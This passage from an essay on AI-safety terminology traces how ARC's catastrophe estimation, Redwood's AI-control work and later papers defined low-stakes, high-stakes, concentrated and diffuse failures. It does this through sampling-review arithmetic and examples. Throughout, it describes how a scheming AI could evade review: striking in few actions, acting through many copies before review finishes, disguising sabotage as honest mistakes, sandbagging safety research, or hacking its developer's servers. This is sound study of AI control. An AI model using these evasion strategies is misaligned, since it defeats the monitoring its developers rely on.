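At that point ARC had not beaten methods based on importance sampling, which draw more samples from the inputs where failures seem likely and then correct for the oversampling. Carey's 2016 proposal had also relied on sampling where the danger seemed greatest.

ARC thinks the estimates only need to be accurate enough to distinguish a system that is deliberately waiting for a chance to do harm from a harmless one. The waiting system will probably misjudge its moment occasionally, so its probability of catastrophe on test inputs should be much higher than the harmless system's, even if both are tiny. Greater accuracy is probably unattainable, since exact calculation is computationally infeasible in general.

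ARC acknowledges two weak points in the argument. The estimate applies only to the chosen distribution of inputs, which may leave out the situation in which the system would actually fail. It also relies on the detector, which ARC would probably build from a weaker AI system that people trust. If the detector has no chance of recognising some catastrophic actions, the estimate will be too low. ARC has not prioritised building a better detector because it considers the estimation problem more likely to make the plan fail.

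### The programme in 2026

A later post on ARC's website, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, gives one researcher's account of the programme, apparently as of 2026. ARC still plans to estimate the frequency of catastrophe and then train a model until the estimate is acceptably small. It now hopes to get the information it needs by recording each new piece of structure as it forms in the model during training.

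The main progress is on what ARC calls mechanistic estimators, which never assume that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. The post illustrates the idea with the question of whether more whole numbers up to 2^30, roughly a billion, have an even or an odd number of prime factors. Each even case scores +1 and each odd case −1, and the task is to estimate the average score. If 1,000 numbers are checked and 530 are even cases and 470 odd, their scores total +60. An ordinary sampling estimate assumes that the rest of the billion numbers lean the same way, so it divides 60 by 1,000 and gives 0.06. A mechanistic estimate starts by presuming that the two cases balance and counts each checked number only for itself, so it divides 60 by 2^30 and gives about 0.00000006.

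The mechanistic answer is better here if the presumption of balance is right, but could be very bad if it is wrong. ARC hopes that whenever such a presumption fails, it fails for a reason that the estimator can take into account. The appeal for AI safety is that a system's good behaviour in tests would no longer count as evidence about its behaviour elsewhere.

ARC conjectures that every type of network has a mechanistic estimator at least as good as sampling, on average over random versions of that network. It calls this the Matching Sampling Principle. Its best result so far is a method for multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of network, that estimates the network's average output on random inputs more efficiently than sampling.

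This is progress since the earlier document, but on an easier problem. The result covers networks with random weights, not the trained networks that matter. It also measures accuracy by absolute error. If a risk is one in a trillion, an estimate that may be off by one in a million is almost useless for measuring it, so the method would have to reach extremely small errors with little compute.

Several other parts of the plan are at an earlier stage. ARC has spent very little time on realistic inputs, such as what people ask a chatbot, though the researcher thinks the remaining questions there are now well defined. It has also recently spent very little time on deciding what behaviour to reward, which the researcher calls the most neglected part of the agenda. To move from random networks to trained ones, ARC needs a way to describe the structure that training creates, and it does not yet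 fully understand a single non-trivial example. The researcher writes that finding good examples on simple models of computation would be a huge win, and that continuing to find none would be "a huge red flag".

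## Why did AI control researchers take over the distinction in 2023 and write "concentrated"?

Redwood's injury experiment tested whether a model could obey one absolute rule. By the end of 2023 the organisation was working mainly on AI control, the study of how developers can stay safe even if their models are working against them. Its researchers kept the distinction between a few decisive actions and many ordinary ones, but used it to study why people who check an AI system's work might still fail to prevent a catastrophe. They called some of those failures "concentrated".

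### From a forbidden sentence to AI control

Shlegeris and Greenblatt recall in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast* that, between the two projects, Redwood spent much of 2022 on interpretability, the attempt to understand what happens inside neural networks. By that December, Shlegeris had become sceptical that it deserved so much of their effort. Redwood published the recording in January 2026, so they were recalling events from some years earlier.

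The change came in 2023, when the researcher Ajeya Cotra asked them in a meeting what they would do if they had to align AI systems right away. Greenblatt spent months on the question. He found that almost every promising method he could state clearly worked by preventing a system from doing something or detecting that it had done it. These methods do not depend on the system having good intentions, and the group came to treat them as a separate field.

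Shlegeris explained the change to Filan in April 2024, in *AI Control with Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt*. He said that Redwood had used "alignment" to mean both that the whole situation is safe and that the AI isn't trying to kill you, and later realized it needed to reason about the two separately.

This gave the number of bad actions a new importance. A developer who assumes that the system may be hostile can't rely much on its average error rate, because a hostile system can choose when to misbehave. But the developer can still ask how many bad actions a catastrophe would require and whether anyone would notice in time. Shlegeris told Filan that an AI company's safety argument would probably be that the AI is very unlikely to break an important security rule before people see strong evidence that it is trying to. Whether that is true depends on how many attempts the AI needs and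 how quickly it can make them.

Redwood's researchers already used the older terms for the distinction. In a 2023 post on evaluating oversight, they defined capability elicitation (getting a model to perform as well as it can) as the part of alignment with a perfect reward signal and no chance of high-stakes failures. Greenblatt recalls in Shlegeris and Greenblatt that they wanted their first control experiment to be "high-stakes", meaning "a small number of safety incidents". Redwood Research's *Reading List* dates the resulting paper to December 2023.

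In that experiment, as in the one on injuries, a single catastrophe was unacceptable. Shlegeris suggested to Filan that somebody should also run a "low-stakes" version, in which a bad action earns one "safety demerit point" and the test continues. Safety would then be measured by the proportion of bad actions. Greenblatt's example was an AI that does many small research tasks and might deliberately get some wrong. He could accept wrong conclusions 0.1 per cent of the time but not 10 per cent.

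"Low-stakes" here describes how researchers score an experiment, so they can make an experiment low-stakes just by changing the scoring rule. Christiano had used the term for a condition of the world.

### Why might a review of some actions fail?

The word "concentrated" appears in a post by Ryan Greenblatt and Fabien Roger, which Redwood Research also dates to December 2023. They describe the control paper as forthcoming, so the post came first.

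Greenblatt and Roger began with the cost of careful review. If people have to examine every line of code that an AI writes, they might often do better to write it themselves. A developer who wants to benefit from the AI can therefore afford careful review of only some of its actions, and Greenblatt and Roger took a random 2 per cent as their baseline. If the AI behaves badly often, some of its bad actions will fall into the sample. They divided the remaining ways to fail as follows:

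- In an auditing failure, the review does not recognise bad behaviour. They identified this with the familiar problem of scalable oversight.
- In a concentrated failure, the AI causes an irreversible catastrophe in so few actions, or so little time, that the review has no chance to catch it.

A concentrated failure can happen in two ways. In a sampling failure, there are so few catastrophic actions that none is sampled. In a latency failure, some are sampled, but the reviewers finish too late.

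The risk of a sampling failure depends on the number of bad actions. If people review a random share p of all actions, the chance that they see at least one of n bad ones is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Greenblatt and Roger worked out a single case, in which a catastrophe takes 20 bad actions and people review 2 per cent of all actions. The chance that all 20 escape review is 0.98^20, or about 67 per cent, so the chance that reviewers see at least one is about 33 per cent. The other rows below use the same formula.

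| Bad actions needed for a catastrophe | Chance that a 2% review includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 20 | 33% |
| 114 | 90% |
| 500 | more than 99.99% |

A review that is very unlikely to include a single decisive act is therefore almost certain to include at least one action from a harm that takes 500. To have a 90 per cent chance of seeing at least one of 20 bad actions, the developer would have to review about 11 per cent of everything the AI does. A reviewer who looks at a bad action may still not recognise it as bad, which is why Greenblatt and Roger had to consider auditing failures as well.

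A sample without any bad actions has the same limitation. Greenblatt told Filan that if people keep checking 1 per cent of an AI's actions and find nothing wrong, they can be sure that it rarely does things they would object to. Out of 100,000 actions, they would check 1,000. Finding none bad is consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true rate as high as 0.3 per cent, or 300 bad actions in the 100,000. The developer can then be fairly confident of avoiding a catastrophe that takes several thousand bad actions, but has learned very little about the risk of one that takes 20.

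### Two kinds of delay

Greenblatt and Roger included time in their definition because of latency failures. If ten thousand copies of the purchasing agent each place one ruinous order on the same afternoon, a 2 per cent review will cover about 200 orders. The reviewers are practically certain to see the problem, but if each review takes two days, the company's money will be gone by then. Greenblatt and Roger noted that with instant review, a 2 per cent sample would be enough to catch a case involving hundreds or thousands of copies.

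One irreversible act can also be a latency failure if people review it only after the AI has carried it out.

Review latency resembles k, the retraining latency in Christiano's definition, but Christiano counted decisions, whereas Greenblatt and Roger were concerned with time. If the company runs ten copies of the purchasing agent instead of one, k rises from 10,000 to 100,000, while a two-day review still takes two days. The length of the review alone doesn't show how much more the copies can do during it.

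Christiano's definition doesn't cover failures that come from reviewing only a sample of actions to save money, because he assumed that the developer could train on all the data up to a certain point. In a low-stakes setting, a sample would usually be enough. If people score a random 2 per cent of actions and the developer gives each score 50 times its normal weight, the training signal is still right on average, but noisier. For the convex losses that Christiano's proof covers, the extra noise raises the limit on total regret by a factor of about √50, or seven, which is tolerable over a long enough deployment. But if one unreviewed action ruins the company, later training on the sample can't undo the harm.

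How someone labels a failure also depends on which review they mean. Greenblatt and Roger expected developers to use several, some quick and others slow and thorough. A quick check might flag an action as suspicious in time, while the thorough investigation that could have confirmed the suspicion finishes too late. They counted this as a latency failure of the thorough investigation.

### Which remedy would have helped?

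Greenblatt and Roger compared their terms with Christiano's. His low-stakes setting is a relaxation, or simplified version, of the whole alignment problem. Their pair of terms is for working backwards from an actual or imagined catastrophe to the technique that would have prevented it. If the cause was an auditing failure, the developer needed reviewers with better judgment. If it was a sampling failure, the developer needed to review more of the actions that mattered, and if it was a latency failure, to review them sooner.

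The two ways of dividing failures overlap. Greenblatt and Roger wrote that under random review, a low-stakes failure is always an auditing failure. By definition, it involves many bad actions over a long period, so reviewers will have sampled some of them and had time to finish reviewing them. If the harm continued, the reviewers must have failed to recognise the harm. A high-stakes failure can belong to either kind.

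| | Reviewers would have recognised the bad actions | Reviewers would not have recognised them |
|---|---|---|
| **Few actions, or little time** | Concentrated failure: the sample missed the actions, or the review came too late | High-stakes auditing failure: for example, an AI hacks its developer's servers in a few actions, and even the best review does not recognise it at once |
| **Many actions over a long period** | No catastrophe, provided that the developer acts on what the reviewers find | Low-stakes failure, which is always an auditing failure |

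Their server example shows that a developer cannot tell from the number of actions alone whether reviewing more of them would help. The hacking takes only a few actions, so it is high-stakes. But reviewing every action immediately would not have helped, because the reviewers would not have understood what they were looking at.

The bottom-left cell rests on an assumption that the terms leave out, which is that someone will act on what reviewers report. Reviewers can recognise a bad action in time, report it, and be ignored. The resulting catastrophe is neither an auditing failure nor a concentrated one, because the reviewers caught the action in time. Greenblatt told Filan a few months later that companies need a plan for what to do when they catch an AI misbehaving, and that people had not discussed this enough.

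Some failures also have more than one remedy. Greenblatt and Roger described a catastrophe that takes ten bad actions. Each has a one-in-five chance of being in the sample, and reviewers recognise a bad action one time in four, so the chance of catching any particular bad action is one in 20. If these chances are independent, the reviewers catch at least one of the ten about 40 per cent of the time. That would rise to 89 per cent if they recognised every bad action they saw, or to 94 per cent if they checked every action without getting better at recognising bad ones. Greenblatt and Roger called this both an auditing failure and a concentrated one, since either improvement would have greatly reduced the danger.

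The independence matters more for extra reviews than for the other remedy. If all ten actions are of a kind that the reviewers never recognise, the money spent on extra reviews is wasted. Christiano's critics had raised this problem of errors with a common cause in 2018.

One commenter asked about harm that shows up only when someone looks at two actions together, such as two pieces of code whose conflicting assumptions create a weakness when combined. A random 2 per cent review would include both pieces only once in 2,500 times. A reviewer who sees just one piece and approves it has arguably made no mistake, so this is not clearly an auditing failure. It is not clearly a sampling failure either, because the sample may well have included one of the two pieces. Christiano's formula handles the case more easily because, as with the 100 preconditions, it assigns the loss to whichever decision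 completes the harmful combination. But that requires a training signal that takes all the earlier decisions into account, which is far more than most reviewers could manage.

Greenblatt and Roger also explained why they did not use outer and inner alignment. People use those terms either for causes of misalignment or for two goals that a developer should achieve and then combine. The 2023 terms instead describe the failure that misalignment leads to and which technique would have to improve. Greenblatt later gave Filan an example that is hard to classify as a failure of either outer or inner alignment. An AI behaves acceptably in training but slightly exploits the people who rate it, then exploits them dangerously in a new situation. Perfect ratings would have prevented this, and understanding the model's internals better might have too. He thought it was more useful to ask first whether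 the AI was scheming, which means behaving well only to gain the power to pursue other aims later.

### Were their complaints about the older terms fair?

Greenblatt and Roger had two complaints about the terms "low-stakes" and "high-stakes", both of which they called minor. One was that some sudden failures are hard to classify. The hacked servers look like a high-stakes failure because a few actions were enough to cause it. Christiano's relaxation assumes that a catastrophe would take a large number of such events. If nobody could notice the behaviour or train it away even under that assumption, the relaxation doesn't help, and the failure is arguably low-stakes. Greenblatt and Roger considered defining low-stakes failures as those that relaxing the stakes would not solve, but added that it is not entirely clear what relaxing a situation means.

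Christiano classified situations, and any situation in which a few actions can cause a catastrophe is not low-stakes, whether or not a reviewer would have recognised those actions. The difficulty arises only when someone applies his word to a single failure, which he did not do, and asks which half of the problem it belongs to. Ziegler had already encouraged that question in 2022 by speaking of "high-stakes-ness" as a class of failures.

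In Christiano's scheme, the case of the hacked servers requires progress on both halves of the alignment problem. If researchers divide the work between those halves, each group may assume that the other is handling this case. Greenblatt and Roger had found a weakness in the division of labour, though not in the definition. Their own terms fit the example better because a failure can be both high-stakes and an auditing failure, and the developer can see from the second label what was missing.

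They also objected to how Christiano's definition treats time. It uses an infinite period and aims for a finite limit on regret, which they found clean but sometimes misleading. Some decisions can be judged only by results that take a year to appear, and a developer will see only a few such years. A review that occupies a large team for many weeks can also happen only a few times.

This account of the definition is not quite accurate. Christiano considered a finite number of decisions, T, and the regret he permits grows with √T. It also grows with k, the number of decisions made before feedback arrives. If results take a year to arrive and the deployment lasts ten years, T is ten times k. For a system that makes more than ten decisions a year, the permitted loss then exceeds everything at stake, ignoring constants, so the guarantee rules nothing out. A tighter limit is possible for convex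 losses, but even then the permitted share of the total is one divided by the square root of the number of feedback rounds. That share is 32 per cent after ten rounds and takes 10,000 rounds to fall to 1 per cent.

A deployment with ten rounds of feedback is therefore not low-stakes by Christiano's formula. The complaint applies better to his informal version, which is about average behaviour over "long periods of time" and includes no figure. A reader who knows only that version might well assume that a few years is enough.

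Christiano didn't dwell on this because a long run of decisions helped him isolate the search for a good training objective. He also proposed judging a system by what people can expect when they evaluate it, which provides feedback without waiting for results. That feedback is only as good as people's predictions, so the developer has swapped a shortage of evidence for a problem of scalable oversight. This is a reasonable exchange for someone studying scalable oversight in theory, but a company deciding what to deploy next year still has very few results to check its predictions against.

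Greenblatt and Roger also argued that the length of a deployment matters because reviewers may have a tiny but real chance of recognising a certain kind of bad action. If that chance is one in 1,000 each time they look, and they review 2 per cent of actions, they would see about ten out of 500 bad actions and have about a 1 per cent chance of recognising at least one. Out of 50,000 bad actions, they would see about 1,000 and have a 63 per cent chance. Over an infinite period they would be certain to succeed, so an analysis that assumes one could rate reviewers as adequate even if they had almost no chance of success in a real deployment. Christiano's argument does not address this because it starts from an exact training signal, with which every bad action counts against the system as soon as it occurs.

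### "Concentrated" as another name for "high-stakes"

Greenblatt and Roger said that people sometimes call concentrated failures high-stakes failures, and elsewhere in the post they wrote "concentrated (aka high-stakes)", so they did not present these failures as a discovery. But they also said that a high-stakes failure can be either a concentrated failure or an auditing failure, which would make "high-stakes" the wider term.

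The post uses "concentrated" in two senses. In the wider sense, which matches "high-stakes", the harm comes from a few actions or a short period of activity. In the narrower sense, the small number of actions or the short period also made the review fail, because it missed the actions or came too late. If a reviewer looks at the server hacking in time but sees nothing wrong, the failure is concentrated only in the wider sense.

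The narrower meaning assumes an expensive review that could have caught the problem. Greenblatt and Roger acknowledged that some safety measures involve no such review, and that dividing failures into auditing and concentrated ones is not very useful in those cases. They thought it might still be useful to separate concentrated failures from non-concentrated ones if different techniques deal with each. This is the wider meaning, which is close to what Redwood had meant by "high-stakes" since 2022.

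"Concentrated" is arguably the better word for that purpose, because it describes how the bad actions are distributed and avoids confusion with the everyday sense of "high-stakes". But it can sound as if the actions must be few, when ten thousand actions in an afternoon also qualify.

The post initially "didn't get much uptake", according to a later commenter who still liked the framing and often referred people to it. Shlegeris and Greenblatt themselves kept using the older words, "low-stakes" with Filan in 2024 and "high-stakes" in their own podcast.

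## How did the vocabulary change after 2023, and did the meaning change with it?

In a talk dated 27 March 2025, Vivek Hebbar of Redwood Research called a group of failures "low-stakes". Two days later Ryan Greenblatt, also at Redwood, called the same group "non-concentrated" or "diffuse". By mid-2026 at least some control researchers preferred "diffuse". The definitions had also changed, mostly in ways that are not apparent from the new words.

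### From "non-concentrated" to "diffuse"

Greenblatt had already returned to the 2023 terms in Redwood Research's *Prioritizing threats for AI control*, where he sorted the harm a misaligned AI could do into three groups. The AI could break its developer's most important security rules, spoil work that affects the risk from AI, or do damage in other ways, such as manipulating people. He called failures of the first kind concentrated because they would mostly take only a few actions. The other two kinds are non-concentrated because they mostly require the AI to behave badly many times.

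He used "badly" to mean differently from how the AI would have behaved if it were not actively misaligned. Christiano also compared each decision with aligned behaviour, but in his formula a poor decision counts whether it comes from hostility or only from poor training.

On 26 March, Greenblatt collected his recent posts as *An overview of AI control*. The series included Redwood Research's *An overview of areas of control work*, in which he equated the two vocabularies by writing "Concentrated failure (high stakes)" and "Non-concentrated failure (low stakes)". He thought concentrated failures could be worth studying even if researchers have an almost perfect but expensive judge of the AI's actions, and that non-concentrated failures are typically most interesting when a good enough judge is hard to get. Redwood's injury experiment and Christiano's low-stakes problem had divided the work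 in much the same way.

Redwood Research's *Notes on handling non-concentrated failures with AI control*, which Greenblatt published on 29 March, contains the earliest use found of "diffuse" for the whole group. He defined non-concentrated failures as the result of many problematic actions over a long period, and also called them "low stakes (or diffuse)". His earlier list of threats had mentioned "diffuse influence and manipulation", but it applied the adjective to only one kind of harm.

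In *Low-stakes Control*, Hebbar (2025) was concerned that AI systems might deliberately do safety research badly. He said that a low-stakes threat takes "a great number of actions", though this "might just be like hundreds". He contrasted this with Redwood's control paper, in which a single piece of bad code was enough for a catastrophe. He added that in a low-stakes setting each action is also "not very incriminating", because it is hard to tell from an honest mistake. Neither Christiano nor Greenblatt and Roger had included this property in their definitions.

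### "Diffuse" gains a second opposite

The newer pair of terms appears in *Diffuse AI Control on Fuzzy Tasks* (Terekhov, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2026), a post published by the Anthropic Fellows Program on 23 June 2026. The post defines concentrated threats as those in which an AI causes a catastrophe through only a few subversive actions, and diffuse threats as behaviours that are "catastrophic only when repeated over time". Hebbar co-wrote the post, but this definition of diffuse threats leaves out how suspicious each action looks.

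Terekhov and colleagues use a separate word, "fuzzy", for tasks that are difficult to grade. Their title has one word for the number of actions and another for the difficulty of judging them, whereas Hebbar had used "low-stakes" for both. The separation is incomplete, because their conclusion still associates diffuse sabotage with hard-to-recognise actions by describing it as "subtly malicious" work.

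Anthropic itself has contrasted "diffuse" with another term, "targeted". In a report on the risk of sabotage by its models, Anthropic (2025) listed "Diffuse Sandbagging" and "Targeted Sabotage" of safety research as separate routes to catastrophe. Sandbagging means deliberately performing worse than one can. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, called the sandbagging "broad/diffuse" in its 28 October review of the report. Anthropic kept both terms in its later report on Claude Opus 4.6, which METR (2026) also reviewed.

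"Broad" and "targeted" suggest a difference in how much of the work the AI spoils, not in how many actions it takes to do so. Suppose an AI purchasing agent treats all its suppliers well except one, which it drives out of business over several hundred orders. Its conduct is targeted in Anthropic's sense but diffuse in Terekhov and colleagues' sense.

Informal usage is more mixed. In one forum discussion of Redwood's experiments, participants wrote of "high-stakes control", "low-stakes failures", "diffuse control research" and "diffuse stakes control". One participant, who had worked on the experiments, explained that the experiments' high-stakes failures were unrelated to the task the AI was supposed to do. The diffuse control research was about AI that spoils the task itself. That difference came from what Redwood chose to study and is not part of anyone's definition, but a reader who learned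 the terms from the experiments could easily think it was.

The table compares these uses with the definitions of 2021 and 2023.

| Date | Author | Few actions | Many actions | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Christiano | No settled name ("handling catastrophes") | Low-stakes | Does only average behaviour matter, over a period much longer than retraining takes? |
| December 2023 | Greenblatt and Roger | Concentrated, high-stakes | Non-concentrated, low-stakes | Did the harm take too few actions, or too little time, for a review of a sample to catch it? |
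| March 2025 | Redwood Research (Greenblatt), on threats | Concentrated | Non-concentrated | Does the harm take few actions or a short time? |
| 27 March 2025 | Hebbar | High-stakes | Low-stakes | How many actions does a catastrophe take, and how incriminating is each? |
| 29 March 2025 | Redwood Research (Greenblatt), notes | Concentrated, high stakes | Non-concentrated, low stakes, diffuse | Does the harm take many problematic actions over a long period? |
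| May 2025 | Buhl and colleagues | High-stakes | Low-stakes | Is a small number of mistakes acceptable, so that continued training can correct them? |
| 2025 | Anthropic | Targeted (a different contrast) | Diffuse | Apparently, how much of the work does the AI spoil? |
| June 2026 | Terekhov and colleagues | Concentrated | Diffuse | Are a few actions enough, or is the behaviour catastrophic only when repeated over time? |

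### Tests that can disagree

The tests can give very different results for the purchasing agent described at the start of this history. Its developer retrains it weekly, so it makes about 200 bad decisions before the first retraining.

If 200 bad decisions are enough for a catastrophe, the situation is not low-stakes in Christiano's sense, because retraining comes too late. By Hebbar's count it can still be low-stakes, because 200 is in the hundreds. Under the 2023 test, the answer depends on whether the reviewers would recognise a bad decision and finish in time, since a random 2 per cent review has about a 98 per cent chance of including at least one of the 200.

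Hebbar's definition also doesn't mention time. If ten thousand copies of the agent each place one ruinous order on the same afternoon, the failure is concentrated by Greenblatt's 2025 definition, which still includes harm done "in a short period of time". Hebbar's definition counts actions, and this failure takes ten thousand of them. Terekhov and colleagues' definitions don't clearly cover it, because ten thousand is more than a few actions and orders placed in one afternoon are barely repeated over time.

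A failure can also require only a few actions without being urgent. A commenter on Redwood Research's list of threats gave the example of one batch of training data that would make the next generation of models misaligned. That might be a high-stakes failure, but people would have plenty of time to find the bad data before training on it.

Greenblatt kept Christiano's link to retraining. In his notes, he wrote that a key aspect of non-concentrated failures is that developers can in principle handle them by scoring a small share of past actions and retraining on the scores. They have time to do this before something goes seriously wrong. Hebbar also connected low stakes with training, but for a different reason: more bad actions give the developer more examples to train on.

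Greenblatt allowed that this correction may come too late, because evidence of bad behaviour can build up too slowly. He wrote that the difference between low and high stakes can therefore be merely quantitative. He thought such a failure might still be better understood as low-stakes or diffuse, since it involves many bad actions.

For example, suppose that a catastrophe requires 1,000 bad actions, and that reviewers check 2 per cent of all actions and recognise one in 100 of the bad ones they check. On average, they will have recognised 0.2 bad actions by the time the catastrophe happens. If retraining needs ten recognised examples to work, supplying them would take an average of 50,000 bad actions. Christiano's formula gives this case the same label as Greenblatt does, because the formula assumes an exact training signal and no single action matters much. Christiano's informal definition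 is harder to apply, because it refers to the time needed "to collect additional data", and here the catastrophe would happen before reviewers had collected enough.

### Does it matter whether the mistakes are deliberate?

In an auditing failure, reviewers do not recognise that an action is bad. Hebbar was concerned with a slightly different problem, in which reviewers may see that an AI's code contains a mistake but not know whether the AI made it on purpose. He wrote that "even if you catch many, you may still be in trouble".

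How much the system's intent matters depends on how the developer plans to respond to its mistakes. A developer who retrains the system on its mistakes doesn't need to know why it made them. Hebbar thought the main advantage of continued training was that the developer doesn't need to know how well an honest system would have performed. But a developer who plans to stop using the system once it proves hostile has to distinguish sabotage from incompetence. This is probably why the condition about incriminating actions was added to the definition. It matters to people who want to catch a hostile AI, and much less to someone who, like Christiano, only wants to know whether training will correct the errors.

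Actions that are weak evidence individually can be strong evidence together. Suppose honest accounts clerks get 5 per cent of their invoices wrong and dishonest clerks get 6 per cent wrong. One mistake raises the odds that a clerk is dishonest by only a fifth, but checking about 4,600 of a dishonest clerk's invoices will typically raise those odds a hundredfold. If auditors check 2 per cent of invoices, the clerk has to handle about 230,000 before they have checked that many.

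The calculation assumes that the auditors know the honest error rate. If it could be anywhere between 4 and 7 per cent, no number of invoices will settle the question. Hebbar expected the same problem with AI. Developers can try to estimate how suspicious an honest version of the system would look, for example from work by people or weaker models, but he thought the estimate would probably not be very good.

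### Four combinations and two names

Hebbar's definition of "low-stakes" joins the number of actions with how incriminating each one is, but his diagram puts them on separate axes. A clerk who wants to ruin an employer can illustrate all four combinations.

| | Each action is plainly dishonest | Each action looks like an honest mistake |
|---|---|---|
| **A few actions are enough** | The clerk transfers the firm's entire balance to a private account (high-stakes) | The clerk types one wrong digit in a bid, which commits the firm to a ruinous contract (no name) |
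| **Hundreds of actions are needed** | The clerk writes a personal cheque on the firm's account every day (no name) | The clerk makes small errors in hundreds of invoices (low-stakes or diffuse) |

Hebbar said that random checks would trivially solve cases like the daily cheques, which may be why such cases seemed not to need a name. But Hebbar's definition of "low-stakes" excludes them, and this changes the term's meaning, because Christiano would have called them low-stakes. His argument about retraining works best in these cases, where no single action matters much and everyone who looks can see what is wrong.

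Cases like the mistyped bid are more worrying. Hebbar called such cases "probably just hopeless" and gave the example of an AI that needs only five actions, each of which looks like an ordinary bug. He thought there was a good chance that sabotage of safety research would be like this.

The danger is that a failed attempt has no consequences for the clerk. A colleague who notices the wrong digit will correct it and suspect nothing, so the clerk can try again with the next bid. Even if colleagues catch nine in ten such errors, the clerk has about a 65 per cent chance of ruining the firm within ten bids. If a clerk tries to transfer the whole balance and colleagues are just as alert, the chance is only 10 per cent, because being caught once means dismissal.

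Calling both cases "high-stakes" hides this difference. The 2023 terms came closer to expressing it because they allowed for a category, high-stakes auditing failure, that the simpler pair lost.

### Is it a spectrum?

Greenblatt treated the difference between the two groups as a matter of degree. In Redwood Research's list of threats he wrote that there will be a spectrum of how concentrated bad behaviour is, and in the overview of control work he called the two kinds of setting "somewhat continuous". Hebbar also used the word "spectrum" and said nobody really knows where research sabotage falls on it. An AI might give a deliberately poor answer each of the 10,000 times people ask it for ideas during a project, which would be very low-stakes. But ten mistakes in code that all the experiments share might also be enough to ruin the project.

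A spectrum is better than two categories because the number of actions needed for a catastrophe has no natural cut-off, but a spectrum can represent only one quantity. Hebbar's spectrum is the diagonal of his diagram, running from a few plainly bad actions to many innocent-looking ones. The mistyped bid and the daily cheques are not on it, so a researcher who asks only how diffuse a threat is will never consider the combination Hebbar thought hopeless.

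The number of actions is also hard to interpret without knowing how quickly the developer can respond. Within a week, the purchasing agent could make the 200 bad decisions needed for a catastrophe. If its developer retrained it every day, the threat would be just as diffuse but much easier to survive, because the agent would make fewer than 30 bad decisions between retrainings and the developer would have about seven chances to correct it.

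### Which words are better?

The word "stakes" can easily mislead. In his talk, Hebbar used "low-stakes" for the threat that AI systems might make safety research fail as a whole, and anyone who knew only the everyday meaning would conclude that he considered this threat minor. "Concentrated" and "diffuse" avoid that confusion. "Non-concentrated" is less helpful because it defines a failure only by what it is not, and a reader of Greenblatt's notes asked him for a realistic central example to keep in mind.

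The newer words misleadingly make the number of actions sound like a fixed property of the threat. Neither "diffuse" nor "low-stakes" refers to retraining, but "low-stakes" does prompt readers to consider how much the developer could lose, which on Christiano's definition depends on how long correction takes.

The hybrid term "diffuse stakes" is arguably accurate, since Christiano's condition was that the value at stake is spread over many decisions, but it is unlikely to catch on. It is more practical to call threats diffuse and deployments low-stakes, and to state how quickly the developer can correct the system.

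### Who gets the credit?

In his earlier post *The prototypical catastrophic AI action is getting root access to its datacenter*, Shlegeris divided alignment into low-stakes and high-stakes regimes "as suggested by Paul", though with some reservations. Greenblatt and Roger quoted Christiano's definition in a 2023 post. In his 2025 list of threats, Greenblatt referred readers to that post instead. Hebbar defined his terms in the talk without naming a source.

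Two months later, Buhl and colleagues still cited Christiano's 2021 post for "low-stakes settings". Their argument relied on his regret bound, which makes sense only with his definition. In 2026 Terekhov and colleagues credited the division between concentrated and diffuse threats to a 2025 work by Hebbar, and did not cite Christiano's post. In these texts, researchers who use Christiano's mathematics have continued to credit him the longest, but there are too few texts to establish a general pattern.
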